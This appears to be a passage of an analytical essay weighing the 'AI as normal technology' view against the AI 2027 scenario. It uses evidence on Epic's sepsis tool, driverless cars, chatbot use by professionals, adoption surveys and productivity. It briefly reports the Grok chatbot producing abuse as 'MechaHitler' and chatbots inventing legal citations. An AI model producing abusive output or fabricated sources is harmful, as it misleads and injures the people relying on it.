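Narayanan and Kapoor's first piece of evidence that safety slows adoption is a review they carried out with two other researchers. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines systems that use machine learning to predict what will happen to an individual and then make a decision about that person. COMPAS, for instance, estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, and judges use its scores when deciding on bail. The group read 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 likely examples, in areas such as lending, hiring, child protection and life insurance.

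In the Knight essay, Narayanan and Kapoor report that most of these systems rely on decades-old statistical techniques, mainly regression with a few hand-picked variables. More complex methods are rare, and they found no use of transformers, the design behind today's language models. They conclude that adoption in these fields lags decades behind invention, and that safety is a major reason, because it is hard to anticipate how a complex model will behave in every situation.

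The review was designed to test whether such systems are legitimate, not to measure how fast they are adopted. The researchers read the top 100 results for "algorithm" in the *New York Times*, articles from another news site, papers from one machine-learning conference, and descriptions of data-science competitions. This is a sensible way to find controversial systems, but not to find out what a typical bank or court uses. The review also predates most professional use of chatbots.

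A more serious difficulty is that organisations may keep old methods because newer ones add little. Wang and colleagues themselves cite a finding that a simple two-variable formula predicts re-arrest almost as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137 variables. They also describe how FICO, the American credit-scoring company, tried more complex models, found them only slightly better, and kept the simpler ones because people could understand them. If the newer method is hardly any better, an organisation that keeps the old one isn't lagging in any way that matters to the forecast.

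The same review contains evidence that high stakes don't reliably make institutions cautious. In 2013 the Dutch government began using an algorithm to detect welfare fraud. The technology may have been old, but no one had shown that it was safe. It wrongly accused 30,000 parents, many of whom ended up in heavy debt, and the scandal eventually brought down the cabinet.

### Epic's sepsis tool

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about a third of the patients who die in American hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the early symptoms are vague. Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of about half of American patients, released a tool in the late 2010s that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every few minutes and alerted staff when it was high.

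Epic reported that if you randomly pick one patient who develops sepsis and one who doesn't, the tool gives the first a higher score 76 to 83% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. Researchers at the University of Michigan checked the tool against 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019 and got 63%. At the alert level they tested, it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or two thirds, while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that even if staff responded only to the first alert for each patient, they would have to examine eight people to find one case.

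The tool's results had looked better than they should have because it drew on the doctors' own decisions. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders blood tests and antibiotics. The tool counts an antibiotic order as a sign of sepsis, so when it recalculates the patient's risk from the electronic record at 12.20, the score jumps. At one o'clock the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A test on old records would credit the tool with a 40-minute warning, even though the doctor had suspected sepsis 20 minutes before the score rose.

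Epic's definition of sepsis onset made the problem worse. Its developers dated onset from the moment a clinician intervened. According to Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, this meant they had built a model to predict which cases doctors recognised, and when doctors recognised them. A warning would be most useful for the cases doctors miss.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect of the leak across 77,582 hospital stays. When they counted every score up to the patient's discharge, the tool ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. When they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, the figure fell to 62%. When they also removed scores from after a doctor had ordered a relevant test or treatment, it fell to 47%, slightly worse than chance. Some of the decline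 may be because hospitals know little about a patient early in a stay, but its size suggests that the tool's scores mostly reflected what doctors were already doing.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the tool to show why institutions should be slow to adopt complex models. Yet hundreds of American hospitals were using it before the Michigan team published its results in 2021. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the researchers blamed loose federal regulation and how easily hospitals could switch the tool on inside software they already had. Although health care is one of the most safety-conscious industries, these hospitals adopted the tool before the testing that should have come first.

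Much the same thing happened after Epic released a revised version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but no one had published an independent test of it across several hospital systems. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) gives these figures and reports the missing test, which covered 227,091 patient visits in four health systems.

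The new version was much better, ranking patients correctly 82 to 92% of the time. When Wong and colleagues moved the comparison back to the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, it still did so 80 to 90% of the time, so most of the old leak seems to be gone. False alarms remained a problem, since only 13 to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis when the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases.

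Comparing the two versions also undermines part of Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation, which attributes the failure to errors that are hard to catch in complex models. The original was a form of regression, the kind of simple technique they found throughout their review, and its replacement is a more complex model built from decision trees. The original failed because of a badly chosen variable and a badly chosen definition of onset, either of which would have misled any kind of model.

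Other results from the new version fit their view better. Each of the four health systems had to adjust the model to its own past patients before switching it on, and the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the four. A hospital that copied another's settings could easily have had far too many alerts or far too few. Each organisation has to do this work for itself, even when the product is already installed.

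Delaying adoption can also harm patients. In a study by doctors at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, emergency patients whose carers could see Epic's warnings received antibiotics sooner than patients given the usual care and, on average, spent more days alive and out of hospital. This single-hospital result doesn't cancel the Michigan findings, since even a mediocre warning may help a busy emergency department that responds to it well. How quickly a hospital should adopt such a tool therefore depends on how staff respond to the alerts as well as on the model's accuracy.

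### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have faced much tighter control than hospital software, because a company needs a government's permission to put an empty car on the road and the failures are public. Google began testing on public roads in 2009. In March 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver on board killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Uber stopped testing for months and sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

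In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after a human-driven car threw her into its path. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service at the end of 2024.

Tesla, by contrast, sold driver assistance to ordinary car owners and required them to keep watching the road. This let it put its software in a very large number of cars while legal responsibility stayed with the drivers. It began a small taxi service in Austin only in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat.

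Waymo, which grew out of the Google project, opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, eleven years after the first road tests. It was giving 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, 250,000 by April 2025. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) put the figure at more than half a million in November 2026. The service therefore grew 25-fold in two years and then roughly doubled in the next year and a half, so it did not reach the million weekly rides that eWeek said the earlier growth rate would bring by early 2026.

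The distance driven has also grown quickly. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) gives Waymo's total up to September 2025. Nine months later the total had passed 270 million miles, so Waymo's cars had driven farther in those nine months than in all the years before.

Waymo calculates that over those 270 million miles its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The first figure represents 841 avoided crashes, which implies about 185 instead of more than 1,000. The second represents 55 avoided crashes, which implies about three instead of 58, so that percentage is based on very few crashes. Americans die on the road at a rate of a little more than one per 100 million miles, so there isn't yet enough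 data to conclude much about deaths alone.

The company has an interest in the result, but an independent study found a similar one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same four cities. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that drivers must report to the police, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Austin was the exception, with a higher rate for Waymo than for human drivers.

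The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, despite the company's record, calling its operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026). Three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco, and another had appeared to try to get round a highway patrol officer who was holding back traffic. The department had already imposed corrective measures after similar incidents in May. The bar will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, although the order covered only California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Its cars kept working in the cities.

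Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the regulator was judging something that an average doesn't capture. The cars repeatedly made a mistake that most drivers would never make, among road workers who had reason to think the road was closed. Aviation engineers would recognise the concern that a rare failure is harder to accept when nobody can predict it and the fix has already failed once.

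Both camps can cite this history. Much of the long delay before the first open service came from the need to prove safety in small steps, because no company could put an unsafe driver on the roads to collect data. Once Waymo's driving was good enough, its service grew quickly. But regulators gave permission for one city and one type of road at a time, and could withdraw part of it within days. If AI agents in other dangerous jobs follow the same course, their spread will look slow for a long time and then fast, with reversals.

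Driving may also be a poor guide to the rest of the economy, because most office work can be checked before it takes effect. No one checks a driverless car's decisions in advance, and the car can kill people who never agreed to use it.

### What doctors and lawyers do with chatbots

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* team, argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor consider only the most conservative. A hospital had to buy a tool like Epic's, connect it to its systems and train its staff, but a doctor needs only a phone to use a chatbot. The paper says that AI has therefore entered medicine and law largely without institutions' permission.

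Scott Alexander, the blogger who turned the scenario into a readable story, is also a doctor. The essay describes how he and a growing number of his colleagues use a language model to check treatment plans for dangers or omissions. It cites one survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year. It says these figures "are the lowest they will ever be".

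These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The 76% apparently covers only doctors who already used general-purpose language models, in which case it doesn't show how many doctors use them at all. Both surveys date from around 2024, and the models have improved a great deal since, so actual use may well be higher now. Neither figure measures how often people use the tools or for what, so the 79% includes even a lawyer who once asked a chatbot to soften an email.

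A defender of the normal technology view can answer that most of this use is mundane. Drafting a letter to a patient or summarising a long judgment may save time without putting anyone at risk, and a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still decides on the treatment. Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish between a system that assists a person and one that acts alone. On this reading, chatbots have spread quickly in medicine and law because professionals kept the decisions, and the safety limit still applies to those decisions.

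The answer is reasonable, but it depends on people checking the AI's work. Lawyers have repeatedly signed and filed briefs without looking up citations to cases a chatbot had invented. Those errors are easy to expose because the other side will search for the cases, and courts can punish the lawyer. A doctor who accepts a plausible but wrong suggestion about a dose leaves no such obvious evidence. As models improve, errors become rarer and people have less reason to look for them, so human review may stop working well before the models are reliable enough to do without it.

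To learn how much professionals rely on chatbots, researchers would need to measure how often a chatbot's answer changed a diagnosis or a legal strategy, and how often someone verified it first. Surveys that ask only whether professionals have used a chatbot don't show this. Until researchers collect those figures, the evidence partly supports both views. *AI 2027* is right that high-stakes professions have not kept AI out, and Narayanan and Kapoor are also right that those professions have so far given it little authority to act without a person.

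### Does competition weaken safety limits or enforce them?

Competition can push a company to release a product before it is ready. The *AI 2027* team gives the example of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. After an update in 2025, it called itself "MechaHitler" and produced abuse for hours. Its owners briefly took it down, and after it returned, millions of people kept asking it to check facts. Those users had suffered no harm they could measure, and the company lost little.

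Uber and Cruise also moved fast, and a single accident started the decline of each company's self-driving programme. Waymo expanded more cautiously and became the market leader. Competition among self-driving companies seems to have rewarded safety, because the injuries were visible, it was clear whose car was involved, and a state agency could withdraw a permit.

Epic's sepsis tool falls somewhere in between. When it missed a case, the result looked like any other case that doctors had caught late, so patients could not have known and hospitals had little reason to switch supplier. Exposing the problem took a research team with access to tens of thousands of records. Epic stopped selling its one-size-fits-all version only after the study and the press coverage that followed, as Wang and colleagues recount. Market pressure alone would probably not have removed it.

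Narayanan and Kapoor respond to such gaps by arguing that governments can and must regulate new dangerous uses as they appear. They point to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Automated high-frequency trading probably contributed. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading in a share for a few minutes if its price moves too far too quickly.

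The example shows that regulators can act quickly after a scare, but not that safety requirements slow adoption. Trading firms had automated long before the crash because the fastest firm made the money. The circuit breakers introduced afterwards made automated trading tolerable but left firms free to continue it. If safeguards in finance and software usually come only after adoption and an accident, the safety argument supports Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that people can correct AI's course more than it supports their forecast that AI will spread slowly.

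Safety requirements slow AI least where no licence is needed and harm would take time to surface. *AI 2027* names three groups whose adoption matters most to its scenario: AI companies, governments and the military. An AI company needs no permit to use its own agents to write code and run experiments, and a mistake in an experiment normally wastes time and computing power. The rules for medical devices and what happened to Cruise therefore give it little reason to hold back.

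## Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies did?

Most office work involves little of the danger that slows AI's spread in hospitals and on roads, and AI has reached office workers very quickly. Whether this counts as fast diffusion depends on the measure. Supporters of the rapid automation view tend to count users, and AI has gained users faster than the personal computer or the internet did. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how long people use AI and what they use it for. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they complain that the two sides disagree even about what is happening now, and that each grows more certain of its view as new figures come out.

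Access to AI, the share of people or firms using it, and intensity of use are easy to confuse. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees buys everyone an AI assistant, so access is 100% on the first day. If 400 employees use it in a given week, 40% of the staff are users. If each of them uses it for two hours of a 40-hour week, they use it for 2% of the company's total working time. All three figures are correct, so enthusiasts and sceptics can quote very different numbers for the same company.

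### The shape of an adoption curve

The share of people using a successful technology tends to follow an S shape. It rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer people remain to take the technology up. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Here s(t) is the share using the technology at time t, t0 is the date when the share reaches half, and k sets the speed of adoption. The share is 10% when k(t − t0) equals −ln 9 and 90% when it equals ln 9, so the rise from 10% to 90% takes 2 ln 9/k, or about 4.4/k years. That is four years if k = 1.1 and 20 years if k = 0.22, which is the kind of pace expected under the normal technology view.

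The formula assumes that everyone eventually adopts the technology. Many technologies level off well below full adoption, and early data can't show where. For example, two technologies might each be used by 1% of firms today and have k = 0.7, but one might eventually reach 20% of firms and the other 90%. After two years their shares would be 3.5% and 3.9%, a difference a survey could easily miss. After ten years they would be 20% and 83%.

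The curve also leaves out intensity of use, since it counts every adopter the same.

### Many users, few hours

In August 2024, Bick, Blandin and Deming ran the first nationally representative US survey of the use of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) reports that 39.4% of adults aged 18 to 64 used it, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT. Among people with jobs, 28% used it for work and 10.6% did so every day.

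They then combined workers' answers about how often and how intensively they used generative AI, and estimated that it was assisting between 0.5% and 3.5% of all American working hours. They assumed that AI made people 25% more productive at the tasks they used it for, the median result of five randomised studies, which implies a gain in output per hour of between 0.125% and 0.875% across the economy. They advised caution, because results from small experiments may not carry over to ordinary workplaces.

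These estimates were probably too low. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the version published in *Management Science* in 2026, put the share of adults using generative AI at 45% and the share of working hours spent using it at 1 to 7%. Workers reported time savings equal to 1.4% of all working hours, more than the highest gain in the first version. As in that version, many adults used generative AI, but for a small share of working hours.

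The team has repeated the survey every quarter since. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes the results through its data service in FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. The figures for weekly use and for hours come from FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

| United States, ages 18 to 64 | 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
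|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 44.6% | 61.8% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Working hours that AI assists | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Working hours that AI saves | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The share of workers using AI each week rose by 39%, and the share of hours involving it rose by 54%. The average weekly user therefore spent only about a tenth more time with AI than before, and most of the growth came from new users. The 2.2% time saving equals 53 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over everyone with a job. It is based on workers' own guesses about how long a task would have taken without AI.

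If every worker eventually uses AI, fitting the logistic curve to the two figures for use at work gives a k of about 0.29, which means use takes about 15 years to rise from 10% to 90%. If only 60% ever do, k is about 0.51, and use rises from 10% to 90% of that lower ceiling in less than nine years. A curve fitted to two points is rough, but it shows that a high k does not always support the rapid automation view, because the same data can fit either a slow rise to universal use or a fast rise to a lower limit.

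Other surveys also find that AI use is widespread but often occasional. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees in February, in which half used AI at work but only 13% did so daily. In the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 30% of those who counted as users at work hadn't used AI in the previous week. Anthropic, however, reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. National averages don't show this heavy use, which matters a good deal to *AI 2027* because the mechanism it describes requires heavy use by AI researchers and engineers but hardly any by workers in unrelated jobs.

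Workers with nearly identical work and access to the same models made different choices about using AI. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation, and asked which ones they did and which they used AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI. But no task had a rate of AI use above 70%, and for most tasks, fewer than half of the people doing them used AI.

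AI's capabilities explain only part of the variation in its use. Scores that predict which occupations language models should affect accounted for between 5% and 53% of it, depending on the score. Clerical workers used AI less than the scores predicted. One such estimate, which Anthropic reproduces, is that language models could in theory help with 90% of tasks in office and administrative jobs. Bick and colleagues suspect that modest technical skills, compliance rules and worries about private data limit clerical workers' use of AI. People with a lot of freedom in how they work used AI more than predicted.

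They also found that workers who used AI for one task were more likely to use it for others, and that influences that pushed people to use it at work predicted use at home too. One explanation is that learning to use AI takes a one-time effort, which people make for a task with an obvious benefit before trying AI elsewhere. If so, use should deepen with experience, even if the models stop improving. This fits the human learning curve that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, though their opponents can reply that nearly two thirds of American adults have already started learning.

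### How many firms use AI?

Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks a large sample of American businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (2026), by the economist Alex Tabarrok, reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025. At that time the question covered only AI used to produce goods or services, which would leave out an office manager who used a chatbot to write emails.

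For a few months the series appeared to be turning down, but this was not the start of a long decline. In November 2025 The Economist used the series to estimate that the share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, with a sharp fall at the largest firms, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". In the same month the Bureau broadened its question to cover AI in any business function, so results from before and after the change are not directly comparable. Under the new wording, the share of firms with at least 250 employees using AI rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

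The consulting firm Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* puts the share of firms of all sizes using AI at 17.3% in mid-November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026. The Census Bureau then changed its survey wording again, because an executive order had told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", and the next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%. Fitting the logistic curve to the eleven months before that change gives k of about 0.5, or roughly nine years from 10% to 90% if every firm eventually adopts AI. Use also varies by industry. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a May rate of 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, and around 14% in retail.

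Firms have become good at predicting their own AI use. TechInformed, citing a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports that in late 2025 a little over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026. Two years earlier, firms had overestimated how much their use would grow. So far, they have not adopted AI much faster than they planned.

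Published rates of business adoption vary widely, depending on who is covered and what counts as adoption. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September. The figure comes from Ramp, which sells company payment cards and expense software. Its customers may well be keener on new software than the average business, and any payment in the month counts, however small. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) contrasts this with a McKinsey survey of 97 countries, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI somewhere. More than a third of respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

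Firm size explains part of the gap between survey estimates of AI adoption. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56.2% of workers, according to Federal Reserve figures cited by TechInformed. A survey of executives that weights firms by number of employees put adoption at 78%, while the Census survey, which counts every firm once, put it at 18%. But when Census researchers weighted their survey the same way in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), the figure rose only to 32%. The rest of the difference must come from who answered and what the surveys asked. For example, a chief financial officer may say that the firm uses AI because one department does.

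Executives outside the United States give similar answers. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives at American, British, German and Australian firms and found that 69% of the firms used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but average use was only an hour and a half a week.

### Against the computer and the internet

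Comparing AI with earlier technologies requires a starting date for each. Bick, Blandin and Deming dated each from its first mass-market product: the IBM personal computer in August 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in April 1995, and ChatGPT in November 2022. Generative AI reached 39.5% of adults after two years, while the internet took two years to reach 20% and the personal computer took three.

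AI's lead was mostly in home use. At work, the 2024 paper found similar adoption rates for AI and the personal computer, and the published version found AI somewhat ahead. The comparison with the internet makes AI's lead look a little larger than it was, because the internet figures cover people of all ages, as the St. Louis Fed explains, while the AI survey stopped at age 64.

ChatGPT spread quickly partly because it ran on devices and networks that people already had, the product of decades of earlier investment. The date when AI began to spread is also debatable. By one estimate that Bick and his co-authors cite, fewer than 6% of American firms used machine learning, computer vision or similar techniques in 2017. Measured from the introduction of those techniques, AI spread slowly for years and then quickly.

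In a 2010 study of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found that countries adopted a new technology on average 45 years after its invention, although newer technologies arrived sooner. Comin and Martí Mestieri later measured separately when a country starts using a technology and how much of it the country eventually uses. They found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they started, but falling further behind in how much they used. This is good historical evidence that a technology can arrive quickly and still be used little, though it concerns whole countries over generations rather than firms over a few years.

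In its Economic Index, which analyses how people use its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) estimated that use per person could become equal across American states within two to five years. Important technologies of the twentieth century took about half a century to spread evenly. The estimate is based on three months of data, from August to November 2025, and assumes that the gap between a state's use and the national average (measured in logarithms) is multiplied by the same factor each quarter. Anthropic estimated a factor of about 0.77 for Claude, which halves the gap in eight months. A factor of 0.99, typical of the older technologies, halves it in 17 years.

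Three months of data is a weak basis for a five-year forecast, and Anthropic warns that its data is compatible with much slower diffusion. Random error in the August figures would also make the states seem to converge, because a state that scored too high by chance would tend to score lower the next time. Even if the estimate holds, states could converge at a low level of use. Anthropic found no sign that countries with little use were catching up.

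### The chart of ChatGPT's first 100 million users

The best-known chart of AI adoption shows that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, while Instagram, Netflix and others took far longer. Narayanan and Kapoor call it perhaps the most misleading evidence for rapid adoption. Instagram, Facebook and Twitter were bound to grow slowly at first because a social network is of little use until one's friends join. Spotify began by invitation only, and Netflix launched with a small catalogue and a subscription fee. They add that Pokémon Go and Threads grew at least as fast as ChatGPT, and that Threads later disappointed.

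They also object that two months is too short for people to have changed how they work. They say the chart shows curious people trying a product that everyone was talking about. A year later, they say, ChatGPT had apparently grown only from 100 million users to 200 million, but the chart ends too early to show this slowdown.

The slowdown in ChatGPT's growth did not last. ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users in February 2025 and 900 million a year later, according to TechCrunch figures quoted by the statistics site VoxBooster. Curiosity alone can't explain growth on that scale more than three years after launch. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the first two months proved little, but the later figures support the people who shared the chart more than its critics.

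Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger example in how people used ChatGPT. OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, in late 2024. Almost a year later, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day, although these were the most capable models available and hundreds of millions of people had access to them. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are enthusiastic early adopters, found the number "frankly pretty depressing".

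OpenAI then launched GPT-5 in August 2025, which could switch automatically to a thinking model when a question needed one. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the share of people using thinking models each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. The widely quoted 1% therefore covered only free users. The most recent comparable figure is for Claude. In the June edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) found that people had switched on extended thinking in between 31% and 34% of the work conversations it examined. That is a share of conversations rather than users, and people who use Claude for work are probably keener than most.

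Both camps can cite this episode. Low use of a capability that millions could access for free supports the claim that deployment is not diffusion. But use among free users then rose at least sevenfold in a few days, without anyone having to learn anything. Where the obstacle is a confusing menu, a company can remove it with one release, and the human learning curve matters less than Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages suggest. They themselves describe GPT-5 as a success in product design.

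The historian of technology who writes the newsletter How to Think About Technology offers a different argument for the normal view. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) describes a familiar sequence in which hype encourages people to experiment, early adopters show what is possible, and everyone else waits until a tool is plainly useful and easy. The historian considers AI already useful for historical research but still finds the pattern of adoption boring. Anthropic sees the same pattern, with early use concentrated in a few places and tasks, but on shorter timelines and with greater intensity than in the twentieth century. The two accounts differ mainly in how much importance they give to the shorter timelines.

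### What has all this use produced?

Programmers are the best group for studying AI's effects on output because they adopted it early and use it heavily. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. But the order may have encouraged developers to submit smaller changes, so customers did not necessarily get twice as much software.

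The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, the formula for bottlenecks implies that coding would have made up about 36% of the work behind a release. Speeding up coding alone could then never raise releases by more than 56%. The true share surely varies between projects, and coding activity is not a direct measure of speed, but a gap this wide is hard to explain unless something other than writing code is holding releases back.

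The two studies are compatible with both views. Proponents of normal technology see people, reviews and customers limiting the gains, as they predicted. Proponents of *AI 2027* also expect such limits for now, but would argue that better agents will eventually do the testing and reviewing too.

The gains are harder to find across the whole economy. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% when the related rise in share prices is included. This increase comes from spending on AI rather than using it, and Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from use "debatable and not large". In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives saw no effect on productivity or employment at their own firms over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by an average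 of 1.4% over the next three.

These answers are hard to reconcile with workers' reports that AI already saves them 2.2% of their hours. Workers may overestimate the savings, or they may spend the time on longer breaks or work that adds little, so that real savings don't raise output. The dip in the productivity J-curve, when firms spend effort on reorganising that statisticians don't count, would also hide gains. None of the surveys can distinguish between these explanations.

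Employment has barely changed either. The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total number of employees over the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease, as Tabarrok notes, and the answers two years earlier were almost the same. The figures count firms rather than jobs, so a few very large employers could cut many jobs without changing the percentages much. They also miss people a firm would have hired without AI, unless the person answering the survey thinks to include them.

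AI's effects may be clearer in wages. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in those with heavy AI use, with no detectable effect on employment. They identified those occupations from records of conversations with Claude. Bick and colleagues list this paper among several that probably measure AI use inaccurately, because the software that sorts chats into tasks usually has no information about the user's job. In a sample of ChatGPT conversations, such software classed more than 15% as editing documents, a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers. The wage result may be right, but it needs to be confirmed with a better measure of who uses AI.

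Both camps predicted stable employment for this period. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen signed the joint statement saying that people would mostly move to other tasks until strong AGI arrived, so none of the national jobs figures published so far contradicts their view.

They would look instead at the firms that have gone furthest. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied one of these from the inside in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. By August 2026, AI agents there were working six hours interactively for every hour that an employee worked. The company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per representative and processing more contracts, and employees' output rose after they took up new AI tools. Junior technical staff also made up a smaller share of its hires. Anthropic sells these agents and employs the researchers, and few companies have a workforce so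 able to adapt. Still, it is an example of intensive AI use changing who a company hires within a few years of the technology's appearance.

Even there, people had become the slowest part of the work. Employees outside technical roles would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so they built tools to keep track of the agents. Managers began to look more for judgement and independence in new staff than for technical knowledge.

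## How could AI agents transform organisations within a few years?

At Anthropic, people are already the slowest part of the work. Supporters of the rapid automation view expect this to last only until AI can do the managing and checking too. They expect AI companies to automate their own programming and then their own research, so that each generation of AI arrives sooner than the last. The result would be an AI worker that a firm could hire like a remote employee, copy at will and run day and night. Firms that used such workers would undercut firms that didn't, and governments would help them for fear of falling behind rival states. Eventually the AI would design machines and factories, and the change would reach the physical economy.

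The order of the steps is meant to answer Narayanan and Kapoor. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander writes that sceptics expect a shortage of computing power to slow AI research, and regulation and slow factory construction to delay the use of AI. If both delays hold, AI improves slightly, automates slightly more of the economy, including chip factories, and then improves slightly again, for decades. Alexander and his co-authors think AI research can speed up enormously before anyone builds another factory. Superintelligence would then appear in a data centre while the world outside had changed little.

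### From automated coding to automated research

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors measure the speed-up with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that the fictional company OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments. The dates below come from the same scenario.

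| Date in the scenario | System | What it can do | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Solves well-specified coding problems very quickly | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Designs and runs experiments almost as well as the top human experts | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Codes better than any person, in 200,000 copies | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | Does most of the research, in 250,000 copies | 10 |
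| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Does AI research better than any person, in 300,000 copies | 50 |

Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress and more computing power for the rest. The tenfold speed-up in algorithmic progress in June therefore makes AI as a whole improve about five times as fast.

AI 2027 takes bottlenecks into account. Its 200,000 copies of Agent-3 match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, yet they only quadruple the pace of research, because experiments still need computing power and extra code helps less and less. By September the copies think 50 times as fast as people, which makes them equal to about 15 million researchers, but research moves only 50 times as fast. AI 2027 also forecasts diminishing returns. If the cost of training a given model normally halved every year, research moving 100 times as fast would halve it every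 3.65 days, but perhaps for only five to ten halvings before researchers ran out of improvements.

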